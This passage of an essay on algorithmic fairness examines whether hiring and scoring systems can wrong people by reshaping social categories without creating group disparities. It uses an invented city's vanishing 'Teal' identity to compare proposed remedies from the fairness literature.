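In *Racial categories in machine learning*, Benthall and Haynes (2018) describe how American law and the census defined race. An act of 1790 offered naturalisation only to "free white" immigrants. In 1922 the Supreme Court denied citizenship to Takao Ozawa, a Japanese man, because he was not Caucasian. A year later it denied citizenship to Bhagat Singh Thind, who came from Punjab, ruling that he was Caucasian but not White. The census listed people of mixed descent as "mulatto" in some decades and added "quadroon" in 1890. From 1930 it counted anyone with known African ancestry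 as Negro.

Compared with this, one bank's scoring system probably changes very little. That does not refute the premise that systems can help produce categories, but the size of their contribution matters for blame and remedies. If laws, courts and censuses account for nearly all of a category's meaning, withdrawing the software would leave the category almost unchanged.

The premise is more persuasive when a company draws up the groups itself. Facebook once let advertisers target Americans by "ethnic affinity", with options such as African American and Hispanic. It assigned users to these groups based on the pages and posts they engaged with, not what they said about their race. Facebook withdrew the feature after ProPublica found that advertisers could use it to illegally exclude people from housing advertisements. Facebook decided who belonged to each group, although it took the names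 and much of their meaning from older racial categories.

### Whether classification can be a wrong in itself

Critics need a moral argument to show that making a category can wrong people, and Jenkins (2020) provides one in *Ontic Injustice*. Jenkins argues that belonging to a social kind partly consists in being subject to certain constraints and having certain options. If those constraints and options wrong the kind's members, then a society wrongs someone merely by making them a member. Jenkins gives the example of slavery in the talk *Gender and Ontic Injustice*. A society wrongs a slave even if the owner never uses force, because it gives the owner the right to use it.

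Slaves and free people have very different rights, so this example does not quite show that such a wrong can occur without a disparity. Segregation is a better example. In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the Supreme Court upheld segregation in railway carriages on the theory that separate facilities could be equal. In practice they were unequal. If the carriages, fares and timetables had been identical, an auditor comparing Black and White passengers would have found no gap in service. Most people today would say that the railway still wronged its Black passengers, because it separated them to mark them as inferior.

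Some researchers already treat classification as a possible harm in its own right. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) lists several such harms, including denying people the chance to identify themselves and reinforcing the belief that differences between social groups are inherent and fixed.

But categories also help people gain recognition and make legal claims. Benthall and Haynes point out that the civil rights laws of the 1960s used the same racial categories as segregation had, and that the census then collected racial statistics partly to help enforce those laws. Interracial parents pressed for official recognition of their children's mixed identity before the census let people choose more than one race. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, describe Indigenous tribes that have collected their own data and resisted "blood quantum",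 an outside standard that defines membership by degree of ancestry. These tribes wanted to control the category rather than abolish it.

Critics therefore have to say what belonging to a category exposes people to, rather than assume that a system wrongs people whenever it creates or strengthens one. The former Teals of Weston may have lost the basis for a discrimination claim, or their neighbours may have stopped treating them as outsiders. A label in a hiring database can do harm comparable to slavery or segregation only if powerful institutions act on it.

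### What other data could reveal

Few would dispute that a test cannot detect a wrong if it gives the same result whether or not the wrong occurred. The natural objection is that the auditor can use a different test. In Weston, an auditor could look up how people described themselves before the software arrived. Suppose the share of applicants calling themselves Teals fell from 10 per cent to zero over ten years, while in Norton, a similar city without the software, it fell from 10 to 7 per cent. If the two cities would otherwise have changed in the same way, the software accounts for 7 of the 10 points. That calculation is also mathematical, so the argument applies to tests that use only tables of group, outcome and decision, not to mathematical tests in general.

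Researchers have already measured some harms that comparisons between groups miss. *Social Norm Bias* (2021) reports that systems adjusted for fairness can still penalise people for following or breaking the norms of their group. For example, a hiring system might recommend women and men at equal rates but mark down the women whose applications sound most typically feminine.

Data collected over time can be hard to interpret. Benthall and Haynes cite a dispute over work by Aliya Saperstein and Andrew Penner, who linked changes in Americans' recorded race to events such as going to prison or receiving welfare. Critics blamed measurement error. Suppose that 10,000 people answer the same two-option question about their race twice, and 1 per cent tick the wrong box each time. About 200 will seem to have changed race although nobody has. If mistakes are more common in the records of former prisoners,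 prison will seem to have caused some of these changes. Similar findings come from Hungary, where people of mixed descent were more likely to identify as Roma when in economic hardship, but even repeated findings need a check for this kind of error.

A study of this sort could show that a system changed a category, but it could not show that anything wrong had happened, just as a gap in approval rates cannot.

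### Using categories without entrenching them

If classifying people can harm them, auditors might do better not to record race or sex. But then nobody could show discrimination by race or sex, which can occur even when the software receives neither. Andrus and Villeneuve give the example of Covid-19 in the United States, where many state and local authorities did not record patients' race. Until the data improved, this hid how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino communities were.

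Collecting the data also carries the risk that organisations will use it for something nobody agreed to. In 2019, the US government introduced PATTERN, a tool trained partly on demographic data, to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending and guide them to suitable programmes. In March 2020, the Bureau of Prisons was told to use it to help decide which prisoners to move to home confinement because of the pandemic. Collecting sensitive data can also make people withdraw. Far fewer Grindr users shared their HIV status on the dating app after they learned that the company had passed it to analytics firms.

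Andrus and Villeneuve also warn that a company holding such data can define fairness to suit itself. Insurers promoted "actuarial fairness", the principle that each person should pay for their own risk, and used it to defend charging some demographic groups more.

Benthall and Haynes argue that a system that ignores race will reproduce racial inequality, while one that uses racial categories, even to reduce inequality, helps keep those categories in place. They suggest having software look for segregation directly, by finding groups of people who live apart or move in separate social networks and who differ in appearance, class or ancestry. Designers would then apply a fairness criterion to those groups.

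This would avoid official racial labels, but software would then define the groups, which is what the critics were worried about. It could also miss discrimination against people who are not segregated. Women and men mostly live in the same neighbourhoods, so a search for residential segregation would not identify them as separate groups.

Which side of the dilemma is more serious depends on the case. A statistician who keeps race data away from decision makers and publishes approval rates once a year probably does little to change what race means, while an advertising platform that sorts people by race to decide what they see may do much more. Andrus and Villeneuve think Hacking's looping effects are unlikely to be the main risk when an organisation collects data only to check for unequal treatment.

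### Which conclusion survives

The argument shows that the criteria are incomplete. Easton and Weston have the same table, so if the software in Weston wronged the Teals, no calculation from that table could reveal it. This is a modest conclusion, since Hardt and colleagues never claimed that satisfying their criterion proves a system fair. But it is a reason for caution, and better records of people's present groups would not remove it.

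Whether the criteria mislead depends on how people present and read the results. A company that tests its gender classifier with two labels and reports "no errors" misleads its customers unless it explains that the test left out everyone who is neither a woman nor a man. Equal figures can also mislead even when the test uses the right groups. Kong imagines a philosophy department that admits 10 of 30 White men and 1 of 3 Black women, a third of each group of applicants. In Kong's view, this perpetuates the shortage of Black women in philosophy, and fairness may require the department to admit two or all three. One can reject that remedy and still agree that equal admission rates do not show that the field treats Black women well.

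The argument does not support dropping the criteria, and few of these critics want to drop them. Kong says fairness research should keep the language of identity but study identities in relation to power. Andrus and Villeneuve say they are not telling people never to use demographic data. Without the criteria, a regulator would know no more about what happened to the Teals, and would find it harder to notice if Weston's employers stopped hiring Blues.

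## What fairness researchers propose in response

Researchers who agree that the fairness criteria are incomplete propose different remedies. Some want to improve the criteria. Others think the field has been testing the wrong thing, and would judge the employer or the labour market along with the software. Weston, the invented city where a form offering only "Green" and "Blue" gradually led the Teals to call themselves Greens, is useful for comparing these ideas. Suppose that Weston's hiring software scores recorded interviews and recommends half of the 500 Greens and half of the 500 Blues, and that managers make the final choice.

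### Tests that allow for chance

A low recommendation rate in a small group may be due to discrimination or chance. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the usual fixed cut-off with a test that accounts for group size. The auditor reports a violation only if chance would seldom produce so large a gap between groups. For large groups, the test relies on the normal distribution. For small ones, it first treats every recommendation rate as equally plausible, then updates that assumption with the data and checks whether a gap of zero lies within the most plausible 95 per cent of values.

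Suppose that 20 of Weston's applicants tell the auditor they still think of themselves as Teals. If the software rejects half of all applicants, it would reject 15 or more of these 20 by chance only about 2 per cent of the time, so that result would be evidence of a problem. But if the job is sought after and the software rejects 90 per cent of all applicants, it would reject all 20 by chance about 12 per cent of the time, so even rejecting the whole group would not be enough to show a problem. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that at this rejection rate the test cannot show a disadvantage for a group of fewer than 35, even if every member is rejected.

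They tried the test on the COMPAS data and on US census income data, splitting each dataset at random 20 times. For one small group in the COMPAS data, a fixed limit of 10 percentage points flagged a violation in about half of the splits, while the new test gave the same result every time. For one large group in the census data, the gap was too big to be chance, but the fixed limit did not flag it because it stayed under 10 points.

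Ferrara's thesis adds two tests of how a system reaches its decisions. One checks whether a ranking still depends on group membership after the auditor accounts for job-relevant features. The other checks whether a program can guess a person's group from how much each feature contributed to their score. Suppose that Weston's software takes an average of 10 points from Blues for their accents and gives them 10 for experience, and does the reverse for Greens. The groups' averages come out equal, but a program could guess an applicant's group from the contributions, and Ferrara treats that as a sign of unequal treatment. This standard is strict, since a system would also fail it if Blues had more experience and the job required experience.

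These tests make audits less likely to mislead people, but they still take the groups from the records. If nobody asks the 20 Teals how they see themselves, the auditor has no group to test. People may also read "no significant violation" as "fair", most likely with small groups, about which auditors can learn least from the data. Testing many groups, on the other hand, can produce false alarms. An auditor who tests 40 groups at the 5 per cent level should expect about two, even if the software treats everyone alike. Ferrara and colleagues also warn that auditors can hide real bias by publishing only the most flattering metric, and urge them to report every metric they tried.

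### Measures designed for one kind of discrimination

Technical papers often use a single variable, A, to stand for either race or gender. Wang (2025) objects in *Identities are not Interchangeable* that methods designed for one may make no sense for the other. Wang's clearest example is a set of test sentences for language models. Its developers started with real stereotypes, such as that women should not work in science and that Asians drive badly, and then applied every stereotype to every group. They therefore counted "Asians should not be in the STEM fields" as a stereotype, although the usual stereotype is closer to the opposite.

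These differences also matter for a hiring tool. American law on age discrimination in employment protects people above 40, so an auditor has more reason to compare them with younger applicants than to use ten-year bands. Sorting Americans into Black and White leaves out about 11 per cent of them, and sorting them into men and women leaves out 1 to 2 per cent. An auditor might sensibly count a multiracial applicant in two racial groups, but counting a non-binary applicant as both a man and a woman could be harmful. New York's rules for hiring audits let auditors exclude any category with less than 2 per cent of the data. In Weston, an auditor could therefore exclude any group of fewer than 20 applicants, which could easily include everyone who is non-binary. Disabled people differ so much from one another that a single average may hide a fault affecting only those who stammer, and Wang suggests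 using interviews to find such problems.

Wang proposes that anyone who applies a measure to a new kind of discrimination should explain why the measure fits. Wang does not want a separate method for every group, since a pay gap, for instance, can mean much the same thing whoever is underpaid.

This partly answers Kong's dilemma about where to stop dividing people, because law, history and the setting all shorten the list of groups to examine. For a chatbot that teaches algebra, Wang would look at gender, race, age and learning ability, and probably leave out marital status. An auditor who knew Weston's history would ask about the Teals even though no form mentions them. But an auditor can know which groups to examine without knowing how they came to exist.

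Wang also gives the best reason for hesitation, which is that generic measures are easier to adopt. Ease of adoption often determines whether anyone measures anything at all. Adding a disability label to an audit an employer already runs may do more for disabled applicants than a specialised audit that no employer will pay for.

### Categories that change with the people in them

In *Subverting machines, fluctuating identities* (2022), Lu, Kay and McKee, who worked at the AI company DeepMind, propose letting the categories themselves change. They describe identity as a loop in which people form categories by using them, and that use then changes the categories. In their view, machine learning breaks the loop because developers fix the categories to suit the model and the people classified cannot alter them.

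They give the example of Bob, who says he is heterosexual in a survey at work but looks only for same-sex relationships on a dating app. If his employer's insurer combines the two records, perhaps to check that gay employees are treated fairly, it has to choose one answer as the true one, although Bob had a reason for giving each answer where he did.

Lu and colleagues sketch two kinds of system that might do better. One uses bilevel optimisation, in which a program makes one choice knowing that another choice will adjust to it:

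x* = argmin F(x, y*(x)), where y*(x) = argmin f(x, y).

Here argmin means the value that makes a quantity as small as possible. In Weston, x could be the list of groups on the form and y the way applicants describe themselves when they see that list. F would measure how badly the list works overall, and f how badly a description suits the person giving it. In one version, one program proposes how to describe someone in a given setting, another estimates how useful that description is, and the person's satisfaction serves as the reward. Lu and colleagues leave several problems open, including whether the system would measure satisfaction or guess it, and how it would handle an identity absent from its training data.

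The other sketch uses a different dataset, in which members of a community describe themselves in their own words and then describe one another. A model is trained on these descriptions to predict how a particular observer is likely to see a particular person. In Weston, it might learn that older recruiters see certain applicants as Teals while younger ones see them as Greens. An auditor could then compare recommendations for the people whom older recruiters would see as Teals. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that such a model would be reliable only for the kinds of people who had contributed to it.

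This proposal responds most directly to the premise that systems help produce groups, because it gives people some say in how they are classified. Another reason to try it is Andrus and Villeneuve's argument that recording something as fluid as gender in a fixed form misrepresents it, and that the people misrepresented can feel invalidated and rejected. But Lu and colleagues built neither system, and shifting groups would make discrimination harder to prove. Suppose the software recommends 40 of 100 Teals. The next year the same people apply with the same results, but 50 of them, including 30 of those recommended, now describe themselves as Greens. The rate for Teals falls from 40 per cent to 20, although the software makes the same decisions. A shift in the other direction could hide a real deterioration, so a regulator would have to keep the old descriptions as well as the new.

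Lu and colleagues question whether today's machines ought to understand people better at all, because companies mostly build models of identity to make money.

### Finding segregated groups without racial labels

Benthall and Haynes propose looking for segregation in the data instead of using racial labels. They base this on an account of how racial categories persist. Society assigns people to races and sorts them into separate neighbourhoods, schools and jobs. The separated groups then get unequal opportunities, and the inequality becomes evidence for treating them as different kinds of people. Benthall and Haynes want designers to work against this cycle by making integration a goal of the system.

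In Weston, the software would ignore the form and look at where applicants live and whom they know. Suppose 90 of the 100 former Teals still live in one district and mostly know each other, and the software recommends only 30 of them. The official audit finds nothing wrong, because the software also recommends 220 of the other 410 Greens, which keeps the overall rate for Greens at 50 per cent. A search for segregation could identify the district and reveal a rate of 33 per cent inside it.

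The method ties the choice of groups to a known cause of inequality, but it needs intrusive data. An employer with enough information about applicants' homes and friends to detect a segregated group could also use it to exclude that group. Dropping the label might not avoid legal trouble either. If nearly everyone in a detected group belongs to one race, a court might see little difference between adjusting scores for that group and adjusting them for race.

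### The five abstraction traps

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Selbst, boyd and colleagues argue that fairness is a property of social systems such as employment, and that software is only one part of such a system. They describe five traps that researchers fall into when they leave out the other parts.

The framing trap is to model too little of the system in which fairness is supposed to hold. Weston's software recommends 250 people from each group, but suppose the managers hire every recommended Green and turn down 60 of the recommended Blues. The hiring rates are then 50 and 38 per cent. Their ratio is 0.76, below the 0.8 required by the four-fifths rule, even though the ratio for the software's recommendations is 1.

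Something similar happened in Kentucky, according to research that Narayanan (2025) quotes in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* After the state introduced risk scores for bail decisions, White defendants benefited more than Black defendants because judges in mostly White rural counties relaxed their bail practices more than judges in racially mixed urban areas. Within any one county, releases rose by similar amounts for both groups, so an audit of the scores alone would have missed the cause.

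Designers fall into the portability trap when they move a tool from one social setting to another without checking that its assumptions still hold. A form with two labels may suit everyone in Easton, where nobody calls themselves a Teal, but cause harm in Weston, where some people do.

The formalism trap is treating a formula as the whole meaning of fairness. An employer may lawfully dismiss a worker for poor performance but not because of race. The worker loses the job either way, but whether the dismissal is legal depends on the employer's reason, which a table of outcomes does not show.

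Designers fall into the ripple effect trap when they ignore how people and organisations respond to a new tool. Selbst and colleagues cite a study of two otherwise identical hospitals that introduced CT scanners. Radiologists and technicians drew the machines into an existing struggle over who could operate them and interpret the results. In Weston, the ripple effect was that landlords and schools copied the software's labels. Of the five traps, this one is closest to the premise that systems help produce groups.

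The solutionism trap is to assume that technology is the answer. Selbst and colleagues propose that designers consider the traps in reverse order, starting with whether to build anything. A Weston employer might find that a paid day of trial work predicts performance better than a recorded interview, and then it would not need the software or have to question its labels.

This approach lets an auditor consider much more, but its weakness is that it has no natural stopping point. Selbst and colleagues concede that including everyone and everything connected with a tool would destroy the benefits of abstraction. They recommend including at least one social element along with the technical one. A company could do that by modelling Weston's managers and still leave out the landlords and schools through which the Teals disappeared.

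### Limits of comparing with an ideal world

In *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) trace the problem to a method they call ideal theorising. A philosopher who uses this method describes a perfectly just society, measures how far the actual one departs from it, and recommends closing the gap. Fazelpour and Lipton argue that fairness researchers do the same on a small scale when they imagine a world with equal rates, turn that ideal into a metric, and adjust the software until the metric improves.

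The ideal can miss some injustices. A judge who refuses parole to every prisoner without reading the files treats all groups equally but wrongs many people. If Weston's software gave everyone a random score, it would satisfy demographic parity on average, but good applicants could fairly complain that nobody had considered their merits.

Closing a gap between groups can also harm some of the people it is meant to help. Lipton and two co-authors showed this in 2018 with data on admissions to a graduate programme in computer science. They studied methods that equalise admission rates for women and men without using an applicant's gender in the decision. Such a method raised the scores of applicants in subfields that women had often chosen, such as human-computer interaction, and lowered them in male-dominated ones, such as machine learning. It therefore penalised women who applied in the subfields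 with the fewest women.

Fazelpour and Lipton prefer to start from a complaint, find its cause, and ask who is able and obliged to address it. In Weston, an investigator would talk to former Teals, trace how the labels spread, and perhaps conclude that the software company should change its form and that landlords should stop copying it. Unlike the fairness criteria, this method could uncover a wrong that leaves no disparity. But it depends on causal knowledge that might take years to gather, while the employer has to decide whom to hire this week.

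The criticism is also less damaging to people who use the metrics modestly. An auditor can compare Greens with Blues without imagining a perfect Weston. Fazelpour and Lipton agree that many metrics are useful diagnostics, but object to using them to certify that a system is fair. They point to the hiring company pymetrics, which used demographic parity to claim that its system was "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias". Bommasani and colleagues later found adverse impact in some of the positions it screened for.

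Fairness researchers also argue that the impossibility theorems do not rule out fairness. The theorems show that a single decision maker, such as a lender or employer, cannot end every disparity by itself, because it controls only its own predictions, while the groups' base rates come from a whole society.

### Substantive fairness and structural injustice

In 2022, Ben Green contrasted formal fairness, which judges a single decision in isolation, with substantive fairness, which also considers the inequality that came before the decision and the consequences that follow it. He argued that the conflict between criteria in the impossibility theorems seems inescapable because researchers allow themselves to change only the algorithm. They could instead reduce the inequality that makes base rates differ, or change the decision so that a low score does less harm.

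A city that took this view might pay for training in the districts that send few qualified applicants, and might guarantee rejected applicants a second way into the job. Both measures could help people however they identify, so they would do the former Teals some good without anyone having to record who they are. But such measures would take years, and most are beyond one employer's power. Until they worked, the employer would still need a threshold, and Green's distinction does not determine where to set it.

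Accounts of structural injustice address how responsibility is divided. The philosopher Iris Marion Young used the term for harm that results when many people follow accepted rules and pursue ordinary aims, without intending it. Atoosa Kasirzadeh applied Young's ideas to algorithmic fairness in 2022. They fit Weston well, because the landlords and head teachers there copied a convenient label without setting out to abolish the Teals.

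On this view, everyone who takes part in shaping a social category shares a duty to change the process, even if no single contribution was decisive. This answers the objection that one system contributes little to the category. But each participant can easily ignore a shared duty, and a regulator cannot fine a social structure. Estimates of each firm's performative power might help assign larger duties to firms with more influence.

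### The tool's purpose and who controls it

Narayanan co-wrote the field's main textbook, an experience he calls "a half-decade-long exercise in disillusionment". He now thinks that asking whether an algorithm is fair is usually a category error. ProPublica's investigation led people to ask whether the COMPAS risk score treated Black and White defendants alike. Even without a racial gap, courts could still have used the score to lock people up for crimes they were only predicted to commit. Narayanan regards the legitimacy of that practice as a separate and important debate.

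For hiring tools, Narayanan would first ask whether they work. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but he knew of none that had let independent researchers test whether the scores predict job performance. Avery and colleagues' 2026 experiment has since provided some evidence about one interview tool, though the tool's score explained very little of the variation in who later found work.

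Narayanan also thinks employers demean applicants by making them perform for a machine. Employers mostly do this when hiring for low-paid work in shops and call centres, and seldom when hiring the software engineers who build such tools. A criterion applied to one system at a time could not reveal that pattern. Weston's software might demean Greens and Blues equally, which supports the critics' premise that a system can wrong people without creating a disparity between groups.

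Narayanan proposes designing the whole organisation around the tool, with explanations for rejected applicants, a right to appeal, and staff who may depart from the score. These protections require staff, which employers largely buy such software to cut. He admits that nobody yet knows the best balance between the protections and the savings from automation.

Researchers can also use quantitative methods to question a tool's purpose. Narayanan describes a survey in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of a particular crime and spending a certain amount of time in jail. The answers implied that pretrial detention is justified only for people who pose an extremely high risk of serious crime, and the researchers concluded that no existing risk assessment could identify such people. This is an argument against using the scores to detain anyone,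 regardless of the error rates for each race.

In 2021, Jenny Davis, Apryl Williams and Michael Yang proposed algorithmic reparation, which goes beyond reform. They reject neutrality as an aim, because a neutral rule applied to an unequal society preserves the inequality, and argue that algorithms should actively help repair past harm. In Weston, this might mean restoring "Teal" to the form and giving extra weight to applicants whose families lost work or standing when the label disappeared. They take seriously the idea that remaking a category can wrong people, who are then owed repair.

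Someone would then have to decide who counts as a Teal, and might reclassify people who have been content to be Greens for years. American law is another obstacle when the group is racial. As Wang explains, a government that uses racial classifications must show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored measure, even when trying to reverse historical discrimination. The standard for gender is somewhat less strict.

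Ragnedda and Ruiu's 2026 proposal would have auditors also examine power, starting before an institution has chosen its objective. In Weston, the auditor might ask who decided what makes an applicant suitable, who drew up the form, and whether anyone affected could have stopped it. The answers could reveal that the Teals had no say, which a table of recommendations would not show. But it is unclear what would count as failing such a test. A company could invite ten Teals to a meeting, ignore everything they said, and report that it had consulted them.

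### Why defenders still want numbers

People who defend the fairness criteria can accept much of this and still object that broad aims are hard to enforce. Suppose Weston passed a law requiring hiring software to respect people's identities and promote justice. Every employer would say its software did so, and a rejected applicant would have no agreed way to prove otherwise. Under the four-fifths rule, anyone with the records can calculate the ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.62 could not credibly claim to meet the 0.8 threshold.

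Some of the best evidence for this answer comes from Narayanan, who reports that companies and governments have generally been willing to fix a clear statistical disparity but have been much harder to persuade to provide explanations or appeals. Amazon scrapped a résumé-screening program after finding that it was biased by gender. Facebook changed how it delivers some advertisements, and a British police force revised a risk tool over concerns that it singled out people from poorer neighbourhoods. Narayanan adds that none of these changes would have happened without public scrutiny and, where necessary, legal action or the threat of it. Amsterdam's decision to abandon its algorithmic welfare system likewise depended on measurements by group.

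The same measurements can also help a company avoid harder questions. Vendors of hiring software got favourable publicity from bias audits while avoiding any test of whether their products worked. Narayanan thinks it is unclear whether fairness work in such cases is merely ineffective or makes things worse, because it is hard to test whether small improvements delay larger reforms.

Disparate-impact law is one possible model for combining a number with broader judgement. Selbst and colleagues point out that the four-fifths rule was only the first step in a legal procedure. The number determines when an employer has to justify its selection method, and the argument that follows can include context that no formula covers.

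In Weston, however, the ratio between Greens and Blues is exactly 1, so the procedure would never begin. Defenders of numbers would need a different figure to trigger it. The city could require every hiring form to include a space for applicants to describe themselves, and require employers to publish each year how many used it and what they wrote. If 100 people wrote "Teal" in the first year and 60 in the fifth, the decline would be on record while there were still Teals to ask about it. A court could easily establish whether an employer had published the figures, but it would need other evidence to decide whether the software had caused the decline or wronged anyone.
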